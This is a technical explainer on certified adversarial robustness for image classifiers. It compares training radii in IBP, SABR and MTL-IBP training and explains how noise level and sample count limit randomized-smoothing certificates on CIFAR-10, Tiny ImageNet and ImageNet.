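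The margin explanation is easiest to follow for Lipschitz networks, where an image's certified $\ell_2$ radius is proportional to its margin. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin must be about 0.20 to certify an image at 36/255 and about 0.40 at 72/255.

If a test image's margin falls 20% short of the training target, training at a radius of 36/255 gives it a certified radius of 28.8/255, so it doesn't count as certified at 36/255. Training at 72/255 instead gives it a certified radius of 57.6/255, well above 36/255. An image then fails at 36/255 only if its margin is less than half the target.

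The drawback is that training then keeps enlarging the margins of images that are already safe. An image with a margin of 0.3 has a certified radius of about 54/255, but a hinge loss with a target of 72/255 still penalises it. As a result, the network may misclassify other images that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

Two Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and LipShiFT, are trained with different final radii. For LiResNet, a residual network, the training radius rises from 0.1 times 36/255 to 2 times 36/255 (that is, 72/255) by the middle of training, then stays there. For LipShiFT, a vision transformer, it stops at 36/255. (The LipShiFT formula reaches the full radius after two thirds of training, although the accompanying text gives three quarters.) The architectures differ too much for a comparison of the networks' accuracies to show which schedule is better.

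Whether a training radius of 72/255 is larger than necessary also depends on the radii at which the network will be evaluated. Researchers often report a single Lipschitz network's certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. A training radius of 72/255 is twice the first, equal to the second and too small for the third.

### What the 2026 hyperparameter search found

Kaulen and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence. Their search could set the training radius anywhere from 1 to 2 times the evaluation radius. They then used fANOVA, a statistical method, to estimate how much of the variation in predicted accuracy was due to each setting.

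For IBP, the factor was highly influential on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, and they report that larger values gave higher certified accuracy. For SABR, it was influential on all the benchmarks they analysed, and for MTL-IBP on many of them. On Tiny ImageNet, they name the scaled radius and a lower weight on the certified loss as the two most important differences between their MTL-IBP settings and earlier ones. Their best MTL-IBP networks there use a factor of about 1.29. One has 39.75% clean and 30.67% certified accuracy, compared with 35.97% and 27.73% for the MTL-IBP network in *CTBENCH*.

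The individual networks they list don't always follow the reported direction. For each trade-off front, the next table compares the IBP network with the highest clean accuracy to the one with the highest certified accuracy. The last column is the weight of the certified loss at the end of training, calculated by treating the listed final $\kappa$ as a fraction of its starting value, following the search's definition.

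| Benchmark | Clean | Certified | Radius factor | Weight of certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 75.26% | 54.29% | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 62.20% | 28.33% | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% | 1.47 | 0.54 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 34.24% | 20.79% | 1.40 | 0.07 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 31.92% | 21.82% | 1.03 | 0.13 |

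At 8/255, the network with higher certified accuracy has the larger reported radius factor, but on Tiny ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it has the smaller one. In those two cases, the network with the larger radius was also trained with much less weight on the certified loss, which probably explains its higher clean accuracy. This fits the idea that radius and weight can partly substitute for each other. We therefore can't tell much from the training radius about how strongly a network was trained for robustness unless we also know the weight.

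For SABR, the direction of the change also depends on the benchmark. Between the network with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest certified accuracy, the factor rises from 1.14 to 1.53 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 1.46 to 1.78 on Tiny ImageNet, but falls from 1.46 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A separate setting controls how much SABR shrinks the box it propagates, and the resulting box is larger for the network with the highest certified accuracy on all three benchmarks.

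MTL-IBP and SABR also attack images during training, and the attack can have a separate radius. For the MTL-IBP network with 79.87% clean and 64.54% certified accuracy at 2/255, the factors from the search were 1.17 for the training radius and 2.28 for the attack radius, and the loss under attack received 99.8% of the weight. At 8/255, the training radius was increased for only one of the three MTL-IBP networks listed, by about 10%, and the attack radius was not increased for any of them.

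The search may have overvalued large factors, which is a reason to be cautious about the importance scores. Complete verification is too slow to run on every candidate, so the search maximised the accuracy certified by faster, incomplete verifiers. These do better on networks with tight bounds, and training at a larger radius tightens bounds. This is unlikely to matter much for IBP at 8/255, where the incomplete and complete verifiers ranked the networks on the front identically. It may matter more for MTL-IBP at 2/255, where the rank correlation was only 0.33, and for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, where it was 0.39.

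A cleaner test would retrain one configuration at, say, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5 times the evaluation radius and change nothing else. Kaulen and colleagues did this with 20 values for the weight of MTL-IBP's certified loss, but not for the radius. The MNIST results are the closest to such a test, but their radii are 0.1 apart, which is too coarse to distinguish a 10% surplus from none. The evidence therefore supports trying a surplus on each new problem, but not any particular value.

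### Training below the evaluation radius

Researchers have paid much less attention to training below the evaluation radius. Kaulen and colleagues didn't allow factors below 1. On MNIST, training below the evaluation radius was not the best choice for any of the 11 combinations of method and evaluation radius in the first table.

Standard training is the extreme case, with a training radius of zero. According to Gowal and colleagues, a standard MNIST network keeps 72.3% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.1 but only 0.4% at 0.2. A standard CIFAR-10 network keeps 12.8% at 2/255 and 0% at 8/255. Their verifier couldn't establish any useful guarantee for these networks within its time limit, even at radii where the networks kept some accuracy under attack.

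For training radii between zero and the evaluation radius, COAP's results give only an upper limit on certified accuracy. The best network for an evaluation radius of 0.2 was trained at 0.2 and certifies 92.73% of test images at that radius. At 0.3, it can certify no more than the 73.08% certified by the best network for that radius, which was trained at 0.3. Its certified accuracy therefore falls by at least 19.6 points, and possibly much more, when the evaluation radius is 50% larger than the training radius.

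How far guarantees extend beyond the training radius depends on how much margin is left there and how quickly it shrinks. Suppose an image still has a certified margin $m$ at the training radius $\epsilon$, and the margin falls by $s$ per unit of radius after that. Its certified radius is then

$$R = \epsilon + \frac{m}{s}.$$

For the single neuron in the first section, $m = 0.1$ at a radius of 0.1 and $s = 3$, which gives the certified radius of about 0.133 found there.

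In a deep network trained with IBP, $s$ probably increases beyond the training radius. Most of the ReLUs in such a network are inactive throughout the training box and add no width to the later intervals. As the box grows, the upper bounds of some of these neurons rise above zero, and their intervals add width. Active neurons add width more slowly once their lower bounds fall below zero, because the ReLU cuts the interval off at zero, but there are usually fewer of them. The margins left at the training radius may therefore run out quickly.

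### When a smaller training radius is worth it

Whether the extra clean accuracy justifies weaker guarantees depends on how often worst-case perturbations occur. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that face a worst-case perturbation at the evaluation radius, and assume pessimistically that the network gets an attacked input right only if the prediction is certified. The expected accuracy is then

$$(1-p)\,C + p\,A(r).$$

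Take the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues tuned for CIFAR-10. The one for 2/255 has 79.87% clean accuracy. The one for 8/255 has 54.18% clean accuracy and 35.27% certified accuracy at 8/255. Suppose attacks have a radius of 8/255 and the first network certifies nothing at that radius. It still has the higher expected accuracy if

$$25.69\,(1-p) > 35.27\,p,$$

which holds when $p$ is below about 42%. If it could certify 15% of images at 8/255, the threshold would rise to about 56%. Training far below the attack radius is therefore the better choice if attacks are rare and a mistake costs the same whether or not an attack caused it.

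The calculation changes if an error under attack does much more harm than an ordinary error, or if a system acts only on predictions it can prove stable. In the second case, a correct prediction without a proof has no value, and the network for 8/255 is better however rare attacks are. An attacker who can choose when to attack also makes $p$ hard to estimate, because attacks may concentrate on the inputs where they do the most harm.

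### When the deployment radius is unknown

A developer may not know how large the perturbations will be in use, and how much accuracy a wrong guess loses depends on the dataset. On MNIST, training for the largest plausible radius is fairly safe. The IBP network trained at 0.4 has the best certified accuracy at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.1 it certifies at least 95.52% of test images, which is at most 2.25 points below the 97.77% for the network trained at 0.2. It also loses 0.6 points of clean accuracy.

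On CIFAR-10, guessing the evaluation radius wrong can considerably reduce certified accuracy, whether the guess is too large or too small. At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network tuned for that radius certifies 64.54% of test images, while the one tuned for 8/255 certifies between 35.27% and 54.18%. The 8/255 network therefore loses between 10.4 and 29.3 points of certified accuracy, as well as 25.7 points of clean accuracy. At 8/255, the network tuned for 2/255 loses up to 35.3 points of certified accuracy but keeps its higher clean accuracy.

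Suppose the evaluation radius is 8/255 with probability $q$ and 2/255 otherwise, and only certified accuracy matters. Even if the network for 2/255 certifies no images at 8/255, it is the better choice when $q$ is below a threshold somewhere between 23% and 45%. Measuring how many images the network for 8/255 certifies at 2/255 would narrow this range. This would take another verification run but no new training.

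For a continuous range of radii, the expected certified accuracy is the average height of the accuracy-radius curve, weighted by how likely each radius is. If all radii from zero to $R$ are equally likely, this is the area under the curve up to $R$, divided by $R$. For the MNIST network trained at 0.4, the earlier bounds on the area imply that the average over radii up to 0.4 is between 92% and 96%.

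If the radius is unknown during training but known when the system is used, a developer can train several networks instead of one and use whichever is best at that radius, achieving the accuracy of the envelope. In randomized smoothing, a developer can also change the noise level after training, although the network may perform poorly at a noise level it wasn't trained on.

Too small a training radius is also harder to notice than too large a one, which lowers clean accuracy on an ordinary test set. When the radius is too small, clean accuracy and certified accuracy at the training radius both look good, so the problem can go unnoticed until someone runs the verifier at the larger evaluation radius.

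## Can a network be trained on boxes smaller than the evaluation radius?

A network can be trained on boxes smaller than the evaluation radius, as long as each box is in the right place. The leading certified training methods at small radii now combine IBP with adversarial training. One of them, SABR, uses an attack to search the full ball for a damaging point, then uses IBP to bound the loss only in a small box around that point. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR's clean accuracy is about ten points higher than plain IBP's, and its certified accuracy is nearly nine points higher. At 8/255, most of this advantage disappears.

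These methods replace the single training radius with two settings, an attack radius and the size of the propagated box. The table shows the CIFAR-10 values for three methods. The IBP settings come from Gowal and colleagues. SABR comes from *Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022), and MTL-IBP from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023).

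| Method | Evaluation radius | Attack radius | Half-width of propagated box |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | – | 2.2/255 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.2/255 |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 4.2/255 | 2/255 |
| IBP | 8/255 | – | 8.8/255 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 8/255 | 5.6/255 |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |

### How SABR places its box

SABR is short for "small adversarial bounding regions". Its main setting is a ratio $\tau$ between 0 and 1, which scales the box relative to the training radius $\epsilon$. For each training image $x$, the method has four steps:

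1. A PGD attack searches the full ball of radius $\epsilon$ for a point $x^*$ with a high loss. Müller and colleagues use eight attack steps.
2. SABR centres a box of half-width $\tau\epsilon$ on $x^*$. If the box would stick out of the ball, SABR moves the centre inwards until it fits:
$$c = \min\big(\max(x^*,\ x-(1-\tau)\epsilon),\ x+(1-\tau)\epsilon\big).$$
3. IBP propagates the box from $c-\tau\epsilon$ to $c+\tau\epsilon$ through the network.
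4. The training loss is the cross-entropy of the resulting worst-case logits.

Suppose $\tau = 0.1$, the evaluation radius is 2/255 and one colour value in the image is 100 on the scale from 0 to 255. The full ball allows values from 98 to 102, and the box has a half-width of 0.2. If the attack raises the value to 102, the box's centre moves back to 101.8 and the box runs from 101.6 to 102. If the attack stops at 101, the centre stays there and the box runs from 100.8 to 101.2. Either way, the box covers a tenth of the allowed range for each value, so with 3,072 values per image it fills $10^{-3072}$ of the ball's volume.

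During ramp-up, $\epsilon$ rises while $\tau$ stays constant, so the box grows in proportion to the radius.

Müller and colleagues tested how much the box's position matters, using $\tau = 0.05$ at 2/255 and the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Centre of the box | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked point, box kept inside the ball | 80.4% | 61.0% |
| Attacked point, box allowed to stick out | 80.0% | 61.9% |
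| Point from a weaker, one-step attack | 80.8% | 58.2% |
| Original image | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Random point | 84.1% | 28.3% |

If the box is centred on the original image, training amounts to ordinary IBP at a radius of 0.1/255, and certified accuracy at 2/255 falls by more than half. Lowering the training radius alone therefore doesn't work nearly as well as SABR. The attack makes the small box useful by training the network on damaging points from the whole ball. Keeping the box inside the ball seems much less important, since the 0.9-point difference could easily be noise on 1,000 images.

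### Why the loss is no longer a bound

The IBP loss is an upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, but SABR's loss can be above or below that worst loss. Both can happen with the two-layer network from the section on larger training radii, which doubles each input. A perturbation of radius $\epsilon$ can lower an output by at most $2\epsilon$, but IBP on the full ball bounds the drop only at $4\epsilon$.

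If SABR's attack finds the worst corner of the ball, moving to the centre of the box lowers the output by $2(1-\tau)\epsilon$. IBP on the small box then allows for a further drop of $4\tau\epsilon$. The total is

$$2(1-\tau)\epsilon + 4\tau\epsilon = 2(1+\tau)\epsilon.$$

For $\tau = 0.1$ this is $2.2\epsilon$, which overestimates the worst drop by 10%, compared with 100% for ordinary IBP. But if the attack leaves the relevant input unchanged, SABR allows for a drop of only $4\tau\epsilon = 0.4\epsilon$, a fifth of the true worst case, so the loss can be low even though the image isn't safe.

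Müller and colleagues compared these estimates with exact worst-case margins on 100 MNIST test images, using networks small enough for mixed-integer programming. SABR's estimates were generally closer to the exact values than those of IBP or a strong PGD attack, but they often missed the true worst case.

After training, a verifier checks the whole ball at the evaluation radius, and its proof is valid for the trained weights regardless of which loss produced them. A poor training loss can reduce the number of images the verifier certifies, but it can't make a certificate false.

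### Mixing the attack and the bound

MTL-IBP keeps the full-size box and reduces its influence on training instead. It computes the loss at an attacked point and the IBP loss over the ball, then takes a weighted average:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{cert}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

This is adversarial training at $\alpha = 0$ and IBP training at $\alpha = 1$. The name refers to multi-task learning, since the network learns both to withstand attacks and to be certifiable.

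De Palma and colleagues also introduce two variants with the same limits at 0 and 1. CC-IBP averages the margins between the true class and the other classes before computing the loss. Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses, which gives

$$L_{\text{Exp}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\,L_{\text{cert}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

For example, in a two-class problem, the true class might lead by 1 at the attacked point, while IBP can only prove that it trails by no more than 9. The adversarial loss is then $\ln(1+e^{-1}) = 0.313$ and the certified loss is $\ln(1+e^{9}) = 9.000$.

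| $\alpha$ | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| 0.01 | 0.400 | 0.341 | 0.324 |
| 0.5 | 4.657 | 4.018 | 1.679 |
| 1 | 9.000 | 9.000 | 9.000 |

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the certified loss makes up 0.09 of the 0.40 total for MTL-IBP, or more than a fifth, so very small weights can still matter. At 2/255, De Palma and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.004$ for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, they chose 0.5 for all three.

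For an evaluation radius of 2/255, they also widened the attack to 4.2/255 while IBP still bounded the ball of radius 2/255. The attacked point may then lie outside the ball that IBP bounds, so the adversarial loss can exceed the certified loss. The wider attack makes the adversarial term count for more. SABR gets a similar effect at this radius with an extra setting that shrinks the IBP bounds by a factor of 0.8 at each unstable ReLU.

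The exact form of the mixture seems to matter little. At 8/255, MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP are within 0.7 points of each other in clean accuracy and 0.4 in certified accuracy. At 2/255, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP have nearly the same clean and certified accuracy, while Exp-IBP has half a point more clean accuracy than CC-IBP but about two points less certified accuracy.

### How tau and alpha move a network along the front

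Lowering $\tau$ or $\alpha$ makes training more like adversarial training and raises clean accuracy. The effect on certified accuracy depends on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with values of $\tau$ from 0.0125 to 1 and tested each one with several verifiers of different strengths. At $\tau = 1$, all the verifiers certified nearly the same share of images. As $\tau$ fell, the share certified by IBP dropped quickly, while the share certified by a complete verifier first rose and then fell.

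Networks with $\tau$ above this peak can't be on the trade-off front, because a lower $\tau$ would improve both clean and certified accuracy. The front begins at the peak, and below it, reducing $\tau$ raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues found a similar pattern for $\alpha$, although it varied with the method and radius. Exp-IBP was especially sensitive to $\alpha$ at 2/255, where all the good values were close to 0.1.

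In the 2026 search by Kaulen and colleagues, $\tau$ and $\alpha$ were among the most important settings on every benchmark. The attack radius and the training radius also shift a network's position on the front.

A more accurate estimate of the worst-case loss during training doesn't guarantee a better network. Müller and colleagues attribute SABR's success partly to a more accurate estimate. If that were the main reason, the best value of $\tau$ or $\alpha$ should be the one that gives the most accurate estimate. De Palma and colleagues tested this for SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP on held-out CIFAR-10 images, using branch and bound, with 15 seconds for each pair of classes, as a stand-in for the exact worst-case loss. The networks with the best combination of clean and worst-case loss were often not those with the most accurate training loss. At 2/255 the better networks came from training losses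 above the branch-and-bound value, and at 8/255 from losses below it.

### Box size and tightness

Bound tightness explains the results better. Tight IBP bounds restrict the weights, which reduces clean accuracy, and training on a smaller box tightens the bounds less.

The pressure falls faster than the box size because many ReLUs that a larger box would activate stay inactive with a small one. Müller and colleagues prove that the average width after a ReLU layer grows faster than the width before it whenever the box centres are more often negative than positive. Shrinking the input box to a tenth therefore shrinks the output intervals to less than a tenth.

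Mao and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with three values of $\tau$ and a range of radii, and found that tightness follows the half-width of the box, $\tau\epsilon$, much more closely than $\epsilon$ itself. In another experiment with the radius fixed at 2/255, lowering $\tau$ from 1 to 0.4 brought tightness below 0.5 and improved both clean and certified accuracy.

Their tightness figures for IBP and SABR on a four-layer network fit this pattern. The SABR box sizes in the next table are approximate because they are based on the ratios Müller and colleagues chose for a larger network.

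| Method | Training radius | Half-width of box | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.2/255 | 0.182 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 2/255 | 0.803 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 5.6/255 | 0.950 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.977 |

A SABR network has looser bounds than an IBP network, but it is still much easier to verify than one trained with PGD alone. Müller and colleagues counted unstable ReLUs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found 1.2% for IBP, 3.7% for SABR and 65.5% for PGD. Branch and bound splits unstable ReLUs into their on and off cases, so there are far fewer cases to check for the SABR network than for the PGD network. On unperturbed images, 35.9% of the SABR network's ReLUs are active, close to the PGD network's 36.5% and well above the IBP network's 26.2%. The SABR network can therefore use more of its capacity for classification than the IBP network can.

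### Why the advantage nearly disappears at 8/255

Kaulen and colleagues retuned IBP and SABR with the same automated search, which makes their results a fairer comparison than the originally published ones. The table gives one network per method and radius.

| CIFAR-10 | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | SABR, clean | SABR, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 71.40% | 55.54% | 81.96% | 64.11% |
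| 8/255 | 52.59% | 35.09% | 54.93% | 34.96% |

At 2/255, SABR leads by 10.6 points in clean accuracy and 8.6 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it leads by only 2.3 points in clean accuracy, and the 0.13-point difference in certified accuracy is well within the noise.

Complete verification can't make up for loose bounds as well at 8/255 as at 2/255, because the larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable and each split can double the number of cases. To stay verifiable, the network needs tight bounds, so training has to propagate a large box. The evaluation radius is four times as large, but SABR's box is 28 times as wide because $\tau$ also rises from 0.1 to 0.7. This makes SABR much closer to IBP, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.004 to 0.5 does the same for MTL-IBP.

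Adversarial training also helps less at 8/255. At 2/255, the PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* keeps 72.41% accuracy under attack, well above SABR's certified accuracy, so a method that makes even part of this robustness provable can gain a lot of certified accuracy. At 8/255, the adversarially trained networks of De Bartolomeis and colleagues keep only about 30% accuracy under attack, less than IBP and SABR can certify.

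A stronger verifier wouldn't help much either. Müller and colleagues certify 35.25% of test images at 8/255 for one SABR network, which keeps 35.70% accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 0.45 points. For their network at 2/255, the gap is 3.2 points.

SortNet, an architecture that limits by design how much its outputs can change under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, does exceed 35%. De Palma and colleagues list it at 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255, about five points more certified accuracy than the IBP-based methods. At 2/255 it is far behind them, with 67.72% clean and 56.94% certified accuracy. The data alone therefore can't explain the lack of progress at 8/255, which seems to come at least partly from IBP-based training of ordinary ReLU networks.

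### The cost of complete verification

Methods that loosen the bounds move some of the computation from training to verification. Müller and colleagues took about 7 hours to train a CIFAR-10 network with SABR and about 28 hours to verify it, using a single GPU for each.

A small share of the images can take up much of the verification time. For the SABR network at 2/255, about 320 of the 10,000 test images withstand every attack but remain uncertified. If verification took 1,000 seconds for each of them, these images alone would take 89 hours.

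Lowering the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds didn't change the final front for Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks at 2/255, as with their MTL-IBP networks. It reduced the total verification time for the SABR networks from 1,585 hours to 227. The shorter limit saves at most 900 seconds per image, so at least 5,400 of the checks must have run for more than 100 seconds under the longer limit. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

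Verification time matters even more for a system that has to prove each prediction before acting on it, because it may not be able to wait even 100 seconds. At 2/255, incomplete verifiers certify 51.35% for the published MTL-IBP network, slightly less than the 52.85% that IBP certifies for the IBP-trained network from *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*. The MTL-IBP network's advantage in certified accuracy at this radius therefore depends on complete verification. Its clean accuracy is higher with either kind of verifier, at 80.11% compared with 66.84%.

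On Tiny ImageNet, the newer methods MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP depend less on slow, complete verification. Using incomplete verifiers, each certified more images than any earlier published result that De Palma and colleagues list, including those from complete verification.

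## How does the noise level set the curve in randomized smoothing?

More noise allows certification at larger radii, but it also makes images harder to classify. The noise level and the number of noisy copies per image together set a radius at which the accuracy-radius curve drops to zero, however good the network is.

Randomized smoothing counts the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image. It doesn't compute bounds inside the network, as IBP does, so it works with networks far too large for complete verification. Its standard guarantee is for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

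### The certificate

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start with any classifier, called the base network, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base network returns most often on such noisy copies. If the base network returns this class with probability $p$, the smoothed prediction is the same everywhere within an $\ell_2$ radius of

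$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function $\Phi$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.841) = 1$ because a standard normal variable is below 1 with probability 84.1%. The radius is zero at $p = 1/2$, and the method abstains when $p$ is lower.

The formula comes from a worst case. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it, and some copies may cross into another class. The top class loses the most copies if the base network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. Its share after the move is then

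$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A real network may be robust beyond this radius, but $p$ alone can't prove it.

If a two-class base network has a flat boundary, smoothing leaves its predictions unchanged, and $R$ is exactly the distance to the boundary at every noise level. The accuracy lost at high noise levels therefore comes from curved boundaries and from noise that hides what the image shows.

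Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound that exceeds $p$ with probability at most 0.001. If 97,800 of the 100,000 copies get that class, the bound is about 97.65%. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this gives a certified radius of about 0.99.

This failure probability applies to each image separately, so a few certificates in a large test set may be false. A correction in the same paper turns the measured certified accuracy into a lower bound that holds with high probability. At 99.9% confidence, the correction subtracts about one percentage point for a test set of 500 images and at most a quarter of a point for 10,000.

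### Training on the same noise

On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about $0.5\sqrt{3072} \approx 28$, while the certified radii at this noise level are all below 2. A network trained only on clean images may classify these noisy copies badly, because its training data included nothing like them.

Cohen and colleagues therefore add noise of the same level to the training images and minimise the ordinary cross-entropy loss. If $q_y$ is the probability that the base network assigns to the true class, then for random noise $\varepsilon$,

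$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_y(x+\varepsilon)\big] \;\ge\; -\log \mathbb{E}\big[q_y(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The left side is the training loss. The right side is low when the network assigns a high average probability to the true class on noisy copies, which usually means that $p$ is high too. Training therefore minimises an upper bound on the right side.

Smoothing can fail badly on a network trained without noise. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed such a network on CIFAR-10. The median class had 91% accuracy before smoothing, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy.

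Smaller mismatches between training and certification noise also reduce certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues kept the certification noise at 0.5 and varied the training noise. Training at 0.5 worked best, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. In IBP training, by contrast, a training radius above the evaluation radius often helps. Certification noise differs from an evaluation radius because it defines the smoothed classifier, which can then be evaluated at any radius.

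### Where the curve drops to zero

The certified radius is largest when all $n$ noisy copies get the same class. Even then, $p$ might be slightly below 1. If it were, the chance of $n$ identical answers would be $p^n$, so the lower confidence bound is the value at which this chance equals the failure probability $\alpha$:

$$p^n = \alpha, \qquad p = \alpha^{1/n}, \qquad R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

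With $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound can't exceed 0.99993, so the largest possible radius is about $3.81\sigma$. The next table gives this cut-off for other numbers of copies at the same $\alpha$.

| Noisy copies | Cut-off | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\sigma$ | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | $2.46\sigma$ | 0.62 | 1.23 | 2.46 |
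| 10,000 | $3.20\sigma$ | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| 100,000 | $3.81\sigma$ | 0.95 | 1.91 | 3.81 |
| 1,000,000 | $4.35\sigma$ | 1.09 | 2.17 | 4.35 |

The network doesn't appear in the formula, so even a perfect one can't extend the curve past the cut-off. Partly for this reason, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* against comparing smoothed classifiers by ACR, since the ranking can change with the number of copies.

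Using more copies is an inefficient way to reach larger radii. Ten times as many copies raise the cut-off from $3.81\sigma$ to only $4.35\sigma$, whereas doubling $\sigma$ doubles the cut-off without extra computation. With 100,000 copies, certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes a surrogate estimator for the radius, describes this computational burden as structural because randomized smoothing estimates $p$ from scratch for every input. The failure probability matters much less than the noise level, since making it a thousand times smaller only lowers the cut-off from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.64\sigma$.

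The drop can be steep because all images whose noisy copies get unanimous answers have the same certified radius. An extreme example is *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which applies smoothing with 200 noisy copies to language models that detect attacks in network traffic. On one dataset, the median certified radius is 0.456 at $\sigma = 0.25$, 0.913 at 0.5 and 1.826 at 1. If the failure probability is 0.001, the cut-off for 200 copies is $1.826\sigma$, which matches all three medians. At least half of the inputs are then at the cut-off, so the median reflects the noise level and the number of copies rather than how far the model's robustness extends.

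### Using the runner-up class

The formula $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ assumes that all copies outside the top class belong to a single rival. If the most common rival has a smaller probability $p_B$, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The runner-up formula gives a radius of 0.53 instead of 0.42 when $\sigma = 0.5$, $p = 0.8$ and $p_B = 0.1$. It can also certify predictions where the top class has less than half of the copies. At the same noise level, $p = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.30$ give a radius of 0.10, while the simpler formula certifies nothing. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues point out in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) that the runner-up formula helps most at high noise levels, where the base network spreads its answers over more classes.

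Its drawback is that it needs a confidence bound for every class, because any of them might be the true runner-up. The safe way is to divide the failure probability by the number of classes, which loosens each bound. Delattre and colleagues reduce this loosening by merging rare classes into one group, so they need fewer bounds.

The runner-up formula helps at smaller radii, where more than one rival class is common, but it doesn't extend the curve to larger radii. When all copies agree, it reduces to the simpler formula with a smaller failure probability for each bound, which lowers the largest radius it can certify. With 100,000 copies and one-sided bounds, this cut-off falls to about $3.74\sigma$ for ten classes and $3.64\sigma$ for 1,000.

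### Certified accuracy at different noise levels

Cohen and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network for each of four noise levels and measured certified accuracy at several $\ell_2$ radii.

| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.12$ | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sigma = 0.50$ | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
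| $\sigma = 1.00$ | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% |

Every pair of curves crosses. The network with $\sigma = 0.25$ leads the one with $\sigma = 0.5$ by six points at a radius of 0.25, but trails it by one point at 0.5 and by seven at 0.75. The networks with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$ are level at a radius of 1. In both cases the network with more noise catches up at about half the other's cut-off, so on this dataset a noise level stops being the best choice well before its curve drops to zero.

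On ImageNet, the networks with less noise keep a higher certified accuracy up to larger radii. These results come from 500 test images, so differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.25$ | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sigma = 0.50$ | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| $\sigma = 1.00$ | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

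The network with $\sigma = 0.5$ still has higher certified accuracy than the one with $\sigma = 1$ at a radius of 1.5. It falls behind at some radius between 1.5 and the $\sigma = 0.5$ network's cut-off at 1.91.

We can separate the two effects of noise by comparing the networks at the same multiple of $\sigma$. A certified radius of $2\sigma$ requires the base network to classify at least 97.7% of noisy copies correctly, whatever the value of $\sigma$. If noise didn't make images harder to classify, the same share of images would meet this requirement at every noise level, and doubling $\sigma$ would stretch the curve to twice its width.

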